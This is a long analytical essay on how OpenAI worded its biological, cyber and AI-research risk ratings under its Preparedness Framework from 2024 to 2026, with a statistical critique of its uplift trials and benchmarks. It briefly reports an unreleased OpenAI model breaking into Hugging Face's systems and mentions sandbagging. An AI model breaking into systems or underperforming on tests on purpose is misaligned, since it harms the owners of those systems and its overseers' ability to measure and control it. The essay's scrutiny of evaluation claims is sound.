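# How OpenAI has worded its dangerous-capability ratings, 2024 to 2026

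## How OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities, and what a rating claims

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, publishes a safety report called a system card with each major model it releases. In one part of the card, OpenAI judges whether the model could help cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Since April 2025, these judgments have covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

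OpenAI's ratings changed considerably in wording between 2024 and 2026. Early in the period, OpenAI wrote of "at most a mild uplift" in biology. In September 2026, it wrote that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, "meets" the highest level in cybersecurity. Better models explain part of the change, but OpenAI also rewrote its policy, which altered what the levels mean and the consequences for the company of saying that a model has reached one. Judging whether the wording changed faster than the test results therefore requires looking at the policy first.

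OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, which has had two published versions. Version 1, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dates from 18 December 2023 and has four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. Version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025 and has only High and Critical. OpenAI dropped the lower two because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". Broadly, a High model in version 2 significantly increases an existing risk, while a Critical model could create a "qualitatively new" one with "no ready precedent".

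### From test scores to a verdict

OpenAI tests for dangerous knowledge using a version of the model with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", commonly called a helpful-only model. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests would do badly on these tests even if it had the knowledge. The testers also give the helpful-only model the strongest settings and the best supporting software they have, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it.

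OpenAI is trying to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they already have. The direct way to measure it is to give one group a search engine and another group a search engine and the model, then compare their results. OpenAI included such comparisons in a sample scorecard in version 1, for biologists with doctorates and for undergraduates, with "X% vs X%" where the results would go.

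Trials take time, and by 2025 OpenAI was releasing models more often. In version 2, OpenAI relies first on "scalable evaluations", automated tests that serve as proxies for dangerous capabilities. Each has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI fixes in advance and treats only as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level. OpenAI can follow these tests with "deep dives", which are laboratory studies, assessments by outside organisations, or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour.

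Staff compile the automated results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across OpenAI. SAG reviews the report and recommends what to do. Its independence is limited because the chief executive, or a designee, appoints its members and chair for one-year terms, makes the final decision on every release, and can decide without SAG. OpenAI says SAG cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

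The published capability determination is OpenAI's judgment of its own product. Outside checks became more conditional between versions 1 and 2. In version 1, OpenAI said that independent third parties would audit its scorecard evaluations at intervals set by SAG. In version 2, it promises independent capability testing for releases that it thinks warrant deeper testing, "when available and feasible". There is also some doubt about who now does the technical work, which version 1 gave to a dedicated Preparedness team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains.

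Outsiders see only a summary. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each category and its reasons for releasing the model, but it reserves the right to redact.

### The levels in the two versions

In biology the definitions turn on who gets help, and with what.

| Level | Version 1 (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Existing experts get "meaningfully improved assistance" towards creating a known threat | No such level |
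| High | An expert can develop a novel threat, or anyone with basic training in a relevant field can create a threat | Novices get "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat |
| Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or anyone at all can create a known one, or the model with laboratory equipment can complete the whole process without a human | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model with laboratory equipment can complete the whole process without a human |

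In both versions, a model is basically High when it brings a known threat within reach of a beginner. They describe the beginner in similar terms. Version 1 gives the example of someone who has taken an introductory undergraduate biology course, and version 2 defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Version 1 rated a model Medium if it only helped experts with known threats. Version 2 has no named level for such a model, so a card can only describe how far it is from High.

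OpenAI dropped two clauses from version 1, which made version 2 more permissive on both points. The first clause rated a model High if it let an expert develop a novel threat of any strength. OpenAI explained that even a weak novel threat would be a leading indicator of catastrophic ones. Version 2 covers novel threats only at Critical, and only if they are highly dangerous. The second dropped clause rated a model Critical if it let a person with no training create a known threat.

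Version 1 mentions a comparison only in its definition of Low, which refers to "existing resources (e.g., textbooks, search engines)", and those improve every year. Version 2 fixes the baseline by measuring assistance relative to "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT came out. A chatbot from 2024 therefore doesn't count as part of what a novice already has. Once one model qualifies as High, equally capable successors will too, even if they give novices no more help than the earlier model did. The fixed baseline also makes a clean trial harder to run, because a control group in 2026 would have to work without any AI, including any built into its search engine.

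Neither version gives a number for how much assistance is "meaningful". The biology rating also doesn't measure everything in its title. Version 1 grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together, while version 2 keeps only the biological and chemical ones. OpenAI notes that it will use its biological evaluations as the indicators for the whole category.

The cybersecurity levels changed between versions 1 and 2, which matters for 2026. In version 2, a High model removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity and write working exploits for them. Version 2 requires it to do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems", whereas version 1 required it "across all software projects". Testers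 could conceivably demonstrate that a model meets the new requirement, which was impossible when it covered all software. In both versions, a model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

For AI self-improvement, which version 1 included in a broader category called model autonomy, High means an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. One of its two indicators includes a number, which is rare. It is met when models improve by a generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

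### What High means for a release

Under version 1, OpenAI rated each model before and after adding safety mitigations, and allowed deployment only if the second rating was Medium or lower. A model first rated High could therefore be released if mitigations lowered its rating. Restricting access to trusted users could count as such a mitigation.

Version 2 assesses capabilities and safeguards separately. The capability rating describes the model without its safeguards, so adding them doesn't change the rating. A separate Safeguards Report sets out how a given release could lead to harm and what measures protect against it, such as refusals that are hard to get round, monitoring of users, and limits on access. If SAG is confident that these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk, it can recommend releasing the model with its High rating unchanged. OpenAI called its earlier practice of re-running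 capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach". That criticism seems fair, because a model's refusal to answer a test question is some evidence of how it refuses but shows very little about what a patient attacker could extract.

The change nonetheless made it much easier for OpenAI to rate a model High. Before April 2025, OpenAI could not release a model whose final rating was High, but afterwards it could do so with extra safeguards, which it could then reuse for the next model. A run of High ratings after that date is therefore weaker evidence of a jump in capability than it would have been under version 1.

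It is hard to tell how strong the safeguards must be. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced version 2, promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimize a risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new structure more sensible than the old one, but objected that the safeguards sections "generally don't say anything about level of assurance" and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". The text of version 2 bears out the objection, since it requires SAG to be confident but doesn't specify how confident. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than that developer.

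### Critical, and the rewrite announced in 2026

The rules for Critical apply earlier, while OpenAI is still developing the model. Version 1 allowed further development only if mitigations brought the rating back to High or lower. Version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it contains no such standard. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level".

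On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It also cited a separate incident in which another of the company's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the same day that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Both that article and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe the existing framework as dating mostly from 2023. That is about right for the Critical definitions, but it understates how much version 2 changed the meaning of High.

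Two weeks later, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra "meets" Critical. The announcement has a section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require, but its link to the Preparedness Framework leads to the page for the April 2025 version.

OpenAI appears not to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework by 1 December 2026, though it has published several documents that could be mistaken for one. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers legal duties in California and the European Union, and OpenAI (2026) said when releasing it that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, covers safeguards from training to release. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, of 30 November, proposes that AI developers share a set of capability thresholds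 based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Those thresholds would be an industry standard, and OpenAI would still need a document defining its own levels. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework therefore appears to be the basis for every rating since April 2025, including Astra's.

### What counts as evidence

Version 2 gives little guidance on how much proof a rating requires. A determination draws on the indicative results and "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. OpenAI sets no probability that SAG must reach and no rule for weighing one test against another. SAG does not have to call a model High when it crosses an indicative threshold.

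The document lists three things SAG can do with a Capabilities Report. It can determine that the model has crossed the threshold, determine that it has not (if the automated tests stayed under their indicative thresholds), or ask for deep dives. The list does not mention rating a model High because of uncertainty, but it opens with "can include", so it does not rule this out. The closest provision is in another section, where OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", even without a formal determination. Three months after publishing version 2, OpenAI gave its first High rating as a precaution, to ChatGPT agent.

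OpenAI regards any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", since better prompting and better tools may later reveal more. If so, tests are better at showing that a model can do something than at showing that it cannot. Showing that a capability is below a level's threshold therefore requires an argument about how much the tests could have missed. Version 2 mentions an upper bound only once, as a response to sandbagging, where a model performs worse on a test than it would under real conditions.

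### A test for reading the verdicts

Let U be the uplift a model gives to novices and T the uplift that would count as High. The evidence supports only a range for U, from a low end L to a high end H (the top of the range, not the level High). Each of the usual verdicts is then one of four kinds of claim.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The model is below the threshold | H < T |
| The model meets the threshold | L > T |
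| There is no definitive evidence that the model meets it | L ≤ T |
| OpenAI cannot rule out that the model meets it | H ≥ T |

Whenever the range straddles T, "no definitive evidence" and "cannot rule out" are both true of the same model with the same results. Most readers find the first phrase reassuring and the second alarming. The phrases differ in the burden of proof, which is to show danger in the first case and safety in the second.

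In an example with invented numbers, T is 20 percentage points on a harmless stand-in task. A hundred novices try the task with the tools of 2021, and 30 succeed. Another hundred have the model as well, and 45 succeed. The estimate of U is therefore 15 points, which is below the threshold. But with groups this small, the standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100), or about 6.8 points, so the 95 percent range runs from roughly 2 to 28 points and includes the threshold. A company with these results could truthfully publish either of the two phrases, but it could not truthfully say that the model is below the threshold, even though its best estimate is.

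If the trial were ten times larger and the success rates stayed the same, the range would shrink to about 11 to 19. H would then be below T, and the company could fairly say "below the threshold", because it would have learned more about the same model. If instead 55 percent of the larger group with the model had succeeded, the range would be about 21 to 29, and the model would meet the threshold.

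A precautionary rating fits none of the four rows because it is a decision and makes no claim about U. The company sees that the range straddles T and applies the safeguards as if L were above T. This can be sensible, but it means that U may be well below T even though the rating is High. When a later card drops the word "precautionary", something about L should have changed.

This is an aid to reading, not OpenAI's method. In biology, OpenAI doesn't publish a number for either U or T. It relies on proxy tests, and an indicative threshold is a score on one of those tests, which may be some distance from T. Scores can overstate U, because a model may answer written questions about laboratory work better than specialists do and still leave a beginner unable to do the work. They can also understate U if the testers prompted the model badly. Adding more questions makes the score more precise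 but does little to reduce the uncertainty about uplift.

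## 2024: "at most a mild uplift" and ratings of Low and Medium

Six weeks after publishing version 1 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reported a human trial of GPT-4, then its most capable model. The trial was of the kind it had sketched in the sample scorecard. OpenAI concluded in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (31 January 2024) that GPT-4 "provides at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy". The words "at most" set an upper limit, so OpenAI needed to show that a larger uplift was unlikely, which is harder than measuring a small one.

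### The January 2024 study

OpenAI recruited 50 experts with biology doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. Anyone in the internet-only half who used generative AI, including AI built into search engines, faced disqualification. The experts with GPT-4 used a helpful-only version, while the students used the standard version and, OpenAI noticed, spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its refusals.

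Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from choosing an idea to release. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing whether the participant had access to GPT-4. An accuracy score of 10 meant the answer contained every key step. Anyone who missed an early step got no credit for the more advanced steps in that part of the task.

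With GPT-4, mean accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Mean completeness scores were 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, though OpenAI warned that chatbots write more down than people do. It found no gain in innovation and no time saved, and people with GPT-4 rated the tasks about as difficult as the others did. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons.

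The Bonferroni correction matters a lot here. A researcher who runs many tests will get some positive results by luck, so the correction divides the usual 5 percent cutoff by the number of tests. OpenAI tested all five metrics on all five tasks for both groups, which makes 50 comparisons. OpenAI doesn't state its divisor, but dividing by 50 would lower the cutoff to 0.1 percent. If the scores on a task had a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure) within each group of 25, GPT-4 would have had to raise the mean score by about 0.95 points to pass the usual cutoff and by about 1.85 points to pass the corrected one.

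OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, with no adjustment for multiple comparisons. OpenAI's text gives no margins of error for the gains, but the footnote allows a rough estimate. If it refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points and to a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, the standard error was at most about 0.52 points. The 95 percent confidence interval could then have extended as high as 1.9 points, roughly twice the measured gain.

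OpenAI did not say how large a gain would be worrying, so it is unclear whether a gain of 1.9 points should be. It did treat an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as "a threshold for increased concern" and counted how many people reached it. On almost every task, more people reached it with GPT-4 than without. Those differences were also not significant, although OpenAI described the effect on the experts' totals as "moderately large".

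A non-significant gain doesn't rule out a concerning one, because the data may be consistent with no uplift or with one much larger than measured. OpenAI acknowledged that a sample of 100 participants allowed "only very large effect sizes to be detected". It also hadn't decided how large an effect would matter, so it couldn't have shown that GPT-4's effect was smaller than that. The study supports saying that OpenAI measured a mild uplift, but not that the uplift was "at most" mild. OpenAI was more careful in its next sentence, where it called the uplift "not large enough to be conclusive".

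OpenAI listed several reasons why the study might understate how much GPT-4 could help an attacker. The participants worked alone, had a time limit, and used GPT-4 without browsing or data analysis tools. The students' small gain also partly reflects refusals caused by GPT-4's safety training, which is a particular problem because a High rating depends on how much a model helps beginners. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

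A large caveat in the other direction was that the tasks measured access to information and did not require participants to make anything. OpenAI had been surprised by how much dangerous material was already online. Since bioterrorism was still rare despite this, it reasoned that the bottleneck was probably laboratory access and expertise. The same reasoning would support its verdict on o1-preview eight months later.

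### The dispute over the statistics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI's results should leave readers "more worried than comforted". He objected mainly to the Bonferroni correction. He wrote that it suits a search through many unrelated comparisons with no prior hypothesis, but that OpenAI had one obvious question to test, whether access to the model makes people more accurate. A single test of that question gives a significant result, as OpenAI's footnote implies. Marcus thought the error was probably inadvertent. He added that no experiment can prove the absence of an effect, least of all one with 25 people in each condition.

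He was right about the correction. OpenAI said it wanted to build a "tripwire", a test that warns of danger. For such a test, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and OpenAI itself wrote that false negatives may be much more harmful than false positives in this field. But it led with the finding that the results were not statistically significant, which it reached using a method designed to avoid false positives.

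Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He pointed out that the experts did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks, which would happen by chance only once in 32 times if each task were an independent coin toss. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to contain stronger biologists would tend to do better on all of them. He also noted that 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 succeeded on the formulation task, against 1 of the 25 without it. With only five successes, chance would produce a split at least that favourable to GPT-4 about 17 percent of the time. These results are a good reason to run a larger trial, which Marcus also recommended, but they don't establish that GPT-4 quadruples an expert's chance of success.

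Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote that public criticism centred on the correction. An earlier trial by RAND, a research institute, had found that language models did not increase access to this kind of information. OpenAI suggested that its larger sample and helpful-only model might explain why it had found more of an effect. In early 2024 the evidence on GPT-4 was therefore thin, and weakly suggested that the model gave experts some help. Neither trial provided much evidence about beginners using a model that didn't refuse.

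### GPT-4o: Low

By August 2024, OpenAI was publishing its findings as framework ratings. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), dated 8 August, rated the speech and text model GPT-4o as Low in three of the framework's four categories and borderline Medium in persuasion. On biology, the card's verdict was that the model "does not advance biological threat creation capabilities sufficient to meet our medium risk threshold". The framework defined Medium by the help a model gives experts, so OpenAI was claiming that GPT-4o did not give experts even that much help.

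OpenAI had run another trial to find out. It randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a helpful-only version of GPT-4o that didn't refuse requests. This time novices as well as experts could get a version that didn't refuse, which removed one of the main weaknesses of the January design. The questions covered the same five stages, and Gryphon Scientific again helped to write them. OpenAI published the pass rates as a plot and did not discuss them in the text.

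The plot is hard to reconcile with the rating. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024), a critique of OpenAI's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) testing by Luca Righetti, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates the pass rates from the plot. It estimates that with only the internet, novices passed 20 to 30 percent of the questions and experts passed 30 to 50 percent, while novices with GPT-4o's help passed 50 to 70 percent. If these estimates are right, GPT-4o raised novices' scores on a written test to at least the level of experts without the model.

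A pass rate can't be compared with the mean scores from January, because it can jump when many people improve slightly and cross the pass mark. Passing a written test also doesn't show that a novice could carry out the work. OpenAI didn't use either point to defend its rating of Low, and it didn't explain in the card what pass rate would have earned a Medium.

The only biology score in the text comes from an automated test of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists tend not to write down. OpenAI had GPT-4o answer each question ten times and took its most common answer, which was right 69 percent of the time. The card gives no human score for comparison.

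### o1-preview: Medium, for experts only

Five weeks later, on 12 September, OpenAI raised the biology rating to Medium for o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. These were its first "reasoning" models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI (2024) said the models "can help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat", which met the Medium threshold. It also said they "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats", because doing so "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

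OpenAI said the risk from helping experts was limited because they already know a great deal, but that the capability "may provide a leading indicator of future developments". Its Safety Advisory Group gave the models the same rating with and without their safety training, "to err on the side of caution". A High rating would have delayed the release.

The evidence for the first half was fairly good. OpenAI asked 44 biology experts to compare pairs of written answers, one from a model and one from a human expert, and collected 5,575 comparisons across several models. It took the human answers from the three highest-scoring ones that experts with internet access had written in the GPT-4o trial, which made the comparison demanding. The graders preferred answers from a version of o1-preview without safety training 72 percent of the time for accuracy and 74 percent of the time for how easily someone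 could carry them out in a laboratory. Six other experts used the same version for a week, and all found it significantly useful beyond the internet, but there was no control group.

In the accuracy comparison, the graders preferred GPT-4o's answers 51.5 percent of the time, so they were about level with some of the best human answers. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low the month before. The move from Low to Medium matches a real difference between the two models, but this result suggests GPT-4o was closer to Medium than its card implied.

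OpenAI also tested the models as agents by giving them a computer and jobs that a laboratory assistant might do. It concluded that they "cannot yet automate biological agentic tasks". The results were erratic enough to raise doubts about the test. One configuration of o1-preview with safety training succeeded on one of the three tasks. The version without safety training, which should have been at least as capable, failed all three.

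OpenAI had much less evidence for the second half of the verdict. None of the biology tests it reported for o1-preview involved novices. It relied instead on the argument that making a biological weapon takes laboratory skill, which a chatbot cannot supply. The premise that skill is needed is plausible, and OpenAI's observation in January that dangerous information is common while bioterrorism is rare gives it some support. A laboratory trial could test whether a chatbot can supply the skill, or enough of it. OpenAI wrote that it was developing such a trial with the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it released o1-preview before that work had produced any published results.

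"Cannot replace" also sets a more demanding standard than version 1's definition of High, which requires only that the model's assistance enable a beginner to create a threat. A model could do that by helping the beginner acquire the necessary skills, without replacing them. To show that o1-preview was below High, OpenAI needed evidence about how well the model could coach a beginner through practical work and diagnose what had gone wrong.

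### The words OpenAI used about novices

In biology, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o did not advance capabilities enough to be Medium and that o1-preview did "not enable non-experts". Neither verdict contains a phrase like "does not meaningfully uplift", though a reader might sum them up that way. Righetti's post, which first appeared on the blog Planned Obsolescence, has a similar subtitle, "OpenAI says o1-preview can't meaningfully help novices make chemical and biological weapons".

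The closest wording is about other subjects. In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI found that the model's voice feature "doesn't meaningfully increase Preparedness risks", referring to the addition of speech to a model that already handled text. In the o1-preview card, OpenAI reported that the models either refused the most serious prompts about planning real-world attacks or did not answer them with "high enough efficacy to indicate an uplift for the threat actors ...".

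OpenAI's actual wording, "does not enable", is a weaker claim than the paraphrase, "does not meaningfully uplift". A model can raise a beginner's chance of success from very low to somewhat less low, which may be a meaningful uplift, while nearly every beginner still fails. OpenAI still stated flatly that the model was below the threshold for High, without the phrase "no definitive evidence", which would have signalled uncertainty.

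### Righetti's case that the tests did not rule out High

Righetti argued that a test can show that a model cannot help a novice only if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and the model clearly fails it. He examined the three multiple-choice tests that OpenAI had used as substitutes for laboratory work. OpenAI scored each by the model's most common answer in 32 attempts. The o1-preview scores in the table are for the version without safety training, except where the final release is noted.

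| Test | What it covers | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 57.4% | 74.5% (final release: 81%) | About 79%, with the internet |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Know-how that is hard to find in print | 66.7% | 69.1% | OpenAI reported none |
| Cloning Scenarios | Predicting the results of multi-step DNA work | 39.4% | 39.4% | About 60%, with specialist software |

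ProtocolQA comes closest to meeting the condition about difficulty. Righetti thought that clear failure on it would be solid evidence that a model couldn't help a beginner. But he found that o1-preview did about as well as the experts, whose score he took from the paper that introduced the test. OpenAI left this comparison out of its card. The final model scored 81 percent, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way because the test has only 108 questions, so the test doesn't separate the model from the experts.

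Righetti could not tell whether 69 percent on the tacit knowledge test was a failure, because OpenAI gave no expert score. Even a perfect expert may not score 100 percent. He noted that only 74 percent of the questions in one respected science test have uncontroversially correct answers, and only 43 percent of the virology questions in another are free of errors. If Gryphon's questions had similar flaws, 69 percent might already match an expert's score.

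OpenAI wrote that o1-preview had "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o on this test. The gap was 2.4 points, which Righetti called "pretty trivial". GPT-4o's score in OpenAI's August card makes the claim look even weaker. It scored 69 percent with ten attempts at each question instead of 32, practically matching o1-preview's September score. The test therefore shows almost none of the improvement that the graders saw in the written answers.

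o1-preview clearly trailed the experts on only one test, Cloning Scenarios, where it got 13 of the 33 questions right. The margin of error runs from about 23 to 56 percent, which is below the experts' 60 percent. Righetti questioned whether this failure meant much. FutureHouse, the research organisation that built the test, wanted to know whether models could assist the research of professional biologists, who need between 10 minutes and an hour for each question. Some dangerous work involves no cloning, and a model that fails a test this hard could still be a useful guide for a beginner.

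He also suspected that o1-preview might have done better with the software that human experts use, or with a person breaking the problems into smaller steps. But he reported that the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, gave o1-preview and other models such tools and found "no clear effect" on their cloning scores. A person's help may matter more. If he read the GPT-4o results correctly, novices working with GPT-4o passed most of the long biology questions, while GPT-4o alone scored close to zero on what seemed to be the same ones. He acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the questions or scoring between the two cards.

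Another test that Righetti cited, BioLP-bench, also has models find mistakes in laboratory protocols. Its creator estimated expert performance at 38 percent and found that o1-preview scored 36 percent, up from 17 for GPT-4o. A commenter on Righetti's post who claimed to have made BioLP-bench urged caution. Two older models with similar scores on ProtocolQA, 48 and 53 percent, had scored 7 and 17 percent on BioLP-bench. If two tests of supposedly the same skill give such different results, neither is a reliable basis for judging what a beginner could do with the model.

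Righetti wrote that he couldn't tell whether o1-preview was High, adding "And I don't know if OpenAI can tell either." He praised the company for publishing enough detail for outsiders to check its reasoning, which he thought other developers did less often. His employer had funded both ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, which would, if anything, have given him a reason to think well of the tests he was criticising.

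Righetti pointed to Anthropic, a rival developer, as an example of how to state this kind of uncertainty. Anthropic had found that its Claude 3 model triggered none of its hard CBRN tests, but estimated a 30 percent chance that the model would trigger at least one within three months as techniques improved. OpenAI published no such estimate for o1-preview and does not appear to have replied publicly to Righetti.

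His argument holds up well against the published results. The two tests most relevant to laboratory troubleshooting did not show o1-preview failing, and the test it did fail was a poor guide to what a novice needs. OpenAI may still have been right that non-experts could not have built a weapon with o1-preview's help. The difficulty of laboratory work makes that likely, and no result in the card contradicts it. But the evidence supported only a claim like "we have no definitive evidence that the model enables non-experts", which is weaker than the one OpenAI published.

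### o1: Medium again, and a question about which model OpenAI tested

On 5 December, OpenAI (2024) published a card for o1, the full version of the model it had previewed in September. The biology rating stayed at Medium. The card included a new test of troubleshooting, the skill Righetti thought mattered most. Gryphon Scientific had asked virologists and molecular biologists about problems they had solved, and OpenAI turned their accounts into 50 open-ended questions, which test troubleshooting better than multiple-choice questions do. The o1 models did only slightly better than o1-preview, but OpenAI found that they beat GPT-4o by at least 11 percent. This gap is clearer than the one on the multiple-choice test, and it gives somewhat more reason to doubt the claim that a chatbot cannot replace laboratory experience.

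The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had a different complaint about the card, arguing in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI had mostly not tested the model it released. He sent the company his questions and a draft on 11 December, and said two days later that he had received no substantive answer.

The card supports part of this. OpenAI tested the released model for disallowed content but ran the Preparedness tests, including those in biology, on a "near-final checkpoint", an earlier saved version. It said the underlying model was the same and the later changes were "incremental" improvements in following instructions and formatting, so it judged that the earlier results still applied.

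OpenAI's September card shows that late changes to a model can matter. The near-final o1-preview, with its safety training, scored 73 percent on ProtocolQA, a little below the human experts, while the released version scored 81 percent, a little above them. The US and UK AI safety institutes also tested a version of o1 before its release, which could have provided an independent check, but OpenAI did not include their results in the card.

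## February to June 2025: models "on the cusp" of High

OpenAI next changed its wording in the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated 25 February. Deep research is a ChatGPT tool that searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds. It runs on an early version of o3, the successor to o1. OpenAI rated it Medium in biology because, like o1-preview, it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. But OpenAI also wrote that several of its biology evaluations showed its models to be "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" make known biological threats, a capability that would earn them a High rating. It expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future".

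Five months earlier, OpenAI had said without qualification that o1-preview did not enable non-experts, reasoning that a chatbot could not replace laboratory skills. The February summary contains neither the denial nor the argument. The closest statement is at the end of the biology results, where OpenAI reports that some experts, who had seen its results and made limited use of deep research, thought "the average novice would not be fully enabled" by it. A model could partly enable most novices, or fully enable the more capable ones, without contradicting that opinion.

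### The evidence in the deep research card

OpenAI did not say which evaluations put its models on the cusp. It published results from six automated tests in biology.

| Test | Deep research | Human baseline | Could the model find answers online? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Above 20% at each of five stages, before safety training | None given | Not stated |
| Virology troubleshooting | 55% (62% before safety training) | 40%, the human average | No |
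| BioLP-bench | Above the experts | 38.4%, experts | Yes, OpenAI assumes |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 28% with browsing, 27% without | 42%, median expert; 54%, expert consensus | Possibly |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 72% with browsing, 68% without | 63%, expert at the 80th percentile; 80%, expert consensus | No |
| WMDP Biology, on hazardous knowledge | 90% | None given | Yes, OpenAI assumes |

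The best evidence that deep research was below High is its score on ProtocolQA. On the multiple-choice version, the released o1-preview had done about as well as human experts. OpenAI rewrote the 108 questions so that models had to supply their own answers, which it called harder and more realistic. It then gave the new version to 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience. Deep research clearly fell short, scoring 14 points below the median scientist, when the margin of error from having only 108 questions is about 8 points.

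The tacit knowledge test suggests the opposite. Luca Righetti had complained in 2024 that OpenAI gave no expert score for it, and OpenAI now supplied one. The new score makes the earlier ratings look odd, because GPT-4o had scored between 67 and 69 percent in 2024, when OpenAI rated it Low. If the questions and scoring stayed the same, GPT-4o was already doing better than four in five experts. In that case, either the test is a poor measure of danger or the Low rating was too generous.

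OpenAI described the long-form test as "reaching a point of saturation", meaning that it would soon stop distinguishing between models. That is a strange description of a test whose only score in the text is "above 20%". OpenAI gave no human score for comparison, so a reader can't tell how good 20 percent is. The released model refused these questions.

OpenAI also asked biosecurity experts from Signature Science, a contractor, to see whether deep research could help design novel threats, an ability that version 1 of the framework counted towards a High rating. The experts found deep research meaningfully better than o1 at this kind of reasoning. But none of the 31 scenarios they analysed reached a High or Critical level, and they judged none of the model's answers to be both novel and technically feasible.

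None of these results measures what a novice can do with the model. To say that its models were on the cusp, OpenAI needed some idea of how far they were from the threshold. The card gives expert baselines for several tests but no way to estimate that distance from them.

### How browsing affected the scores

A model that can search the web may find a test's answers instead of working them out, which OpenAI calls contamination. Leaving the test out of the training data used to prevent much of this contamination, but a browsing model can also look up answer keys, published solutions and online discussions during the test.

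The effect seems to have been small in biology. Browsing raised the released model's score by 2 points on BioLP-bench, 3 on WMDP Biology and 1 on ProtocolQA, the three tests with some risk of leaked answers. It raised the score on the tacit knowledge test by 4 points, although its questions were unpublished. But comparing scores with and without browsing can't detect answers that a model learned in training, so the scores on the two published benchmarks are somewhat more doubtful.

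Contamination had a much larger effect in cybersecurity, where OpenAI used hacking exercises whose solutions were online. When it excluded attempts in which the model had found hints or answers, the success rate with browsing fell from 56.8 to 39 percent on college-level exercises and from 29.6 to 17.7 percent on professional ones. After that correction, browsing gave no clear advantage.

OpenAI thought browsing helped on the virology test because the model found useful background information, not the answers, which would have been contamination. Finding such information is a real ability, but a novice with a search engine might have found some of the same pages, so a higher score with browsing doesn't translate directly into uplift.

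### A forecast attached to a Medium rating

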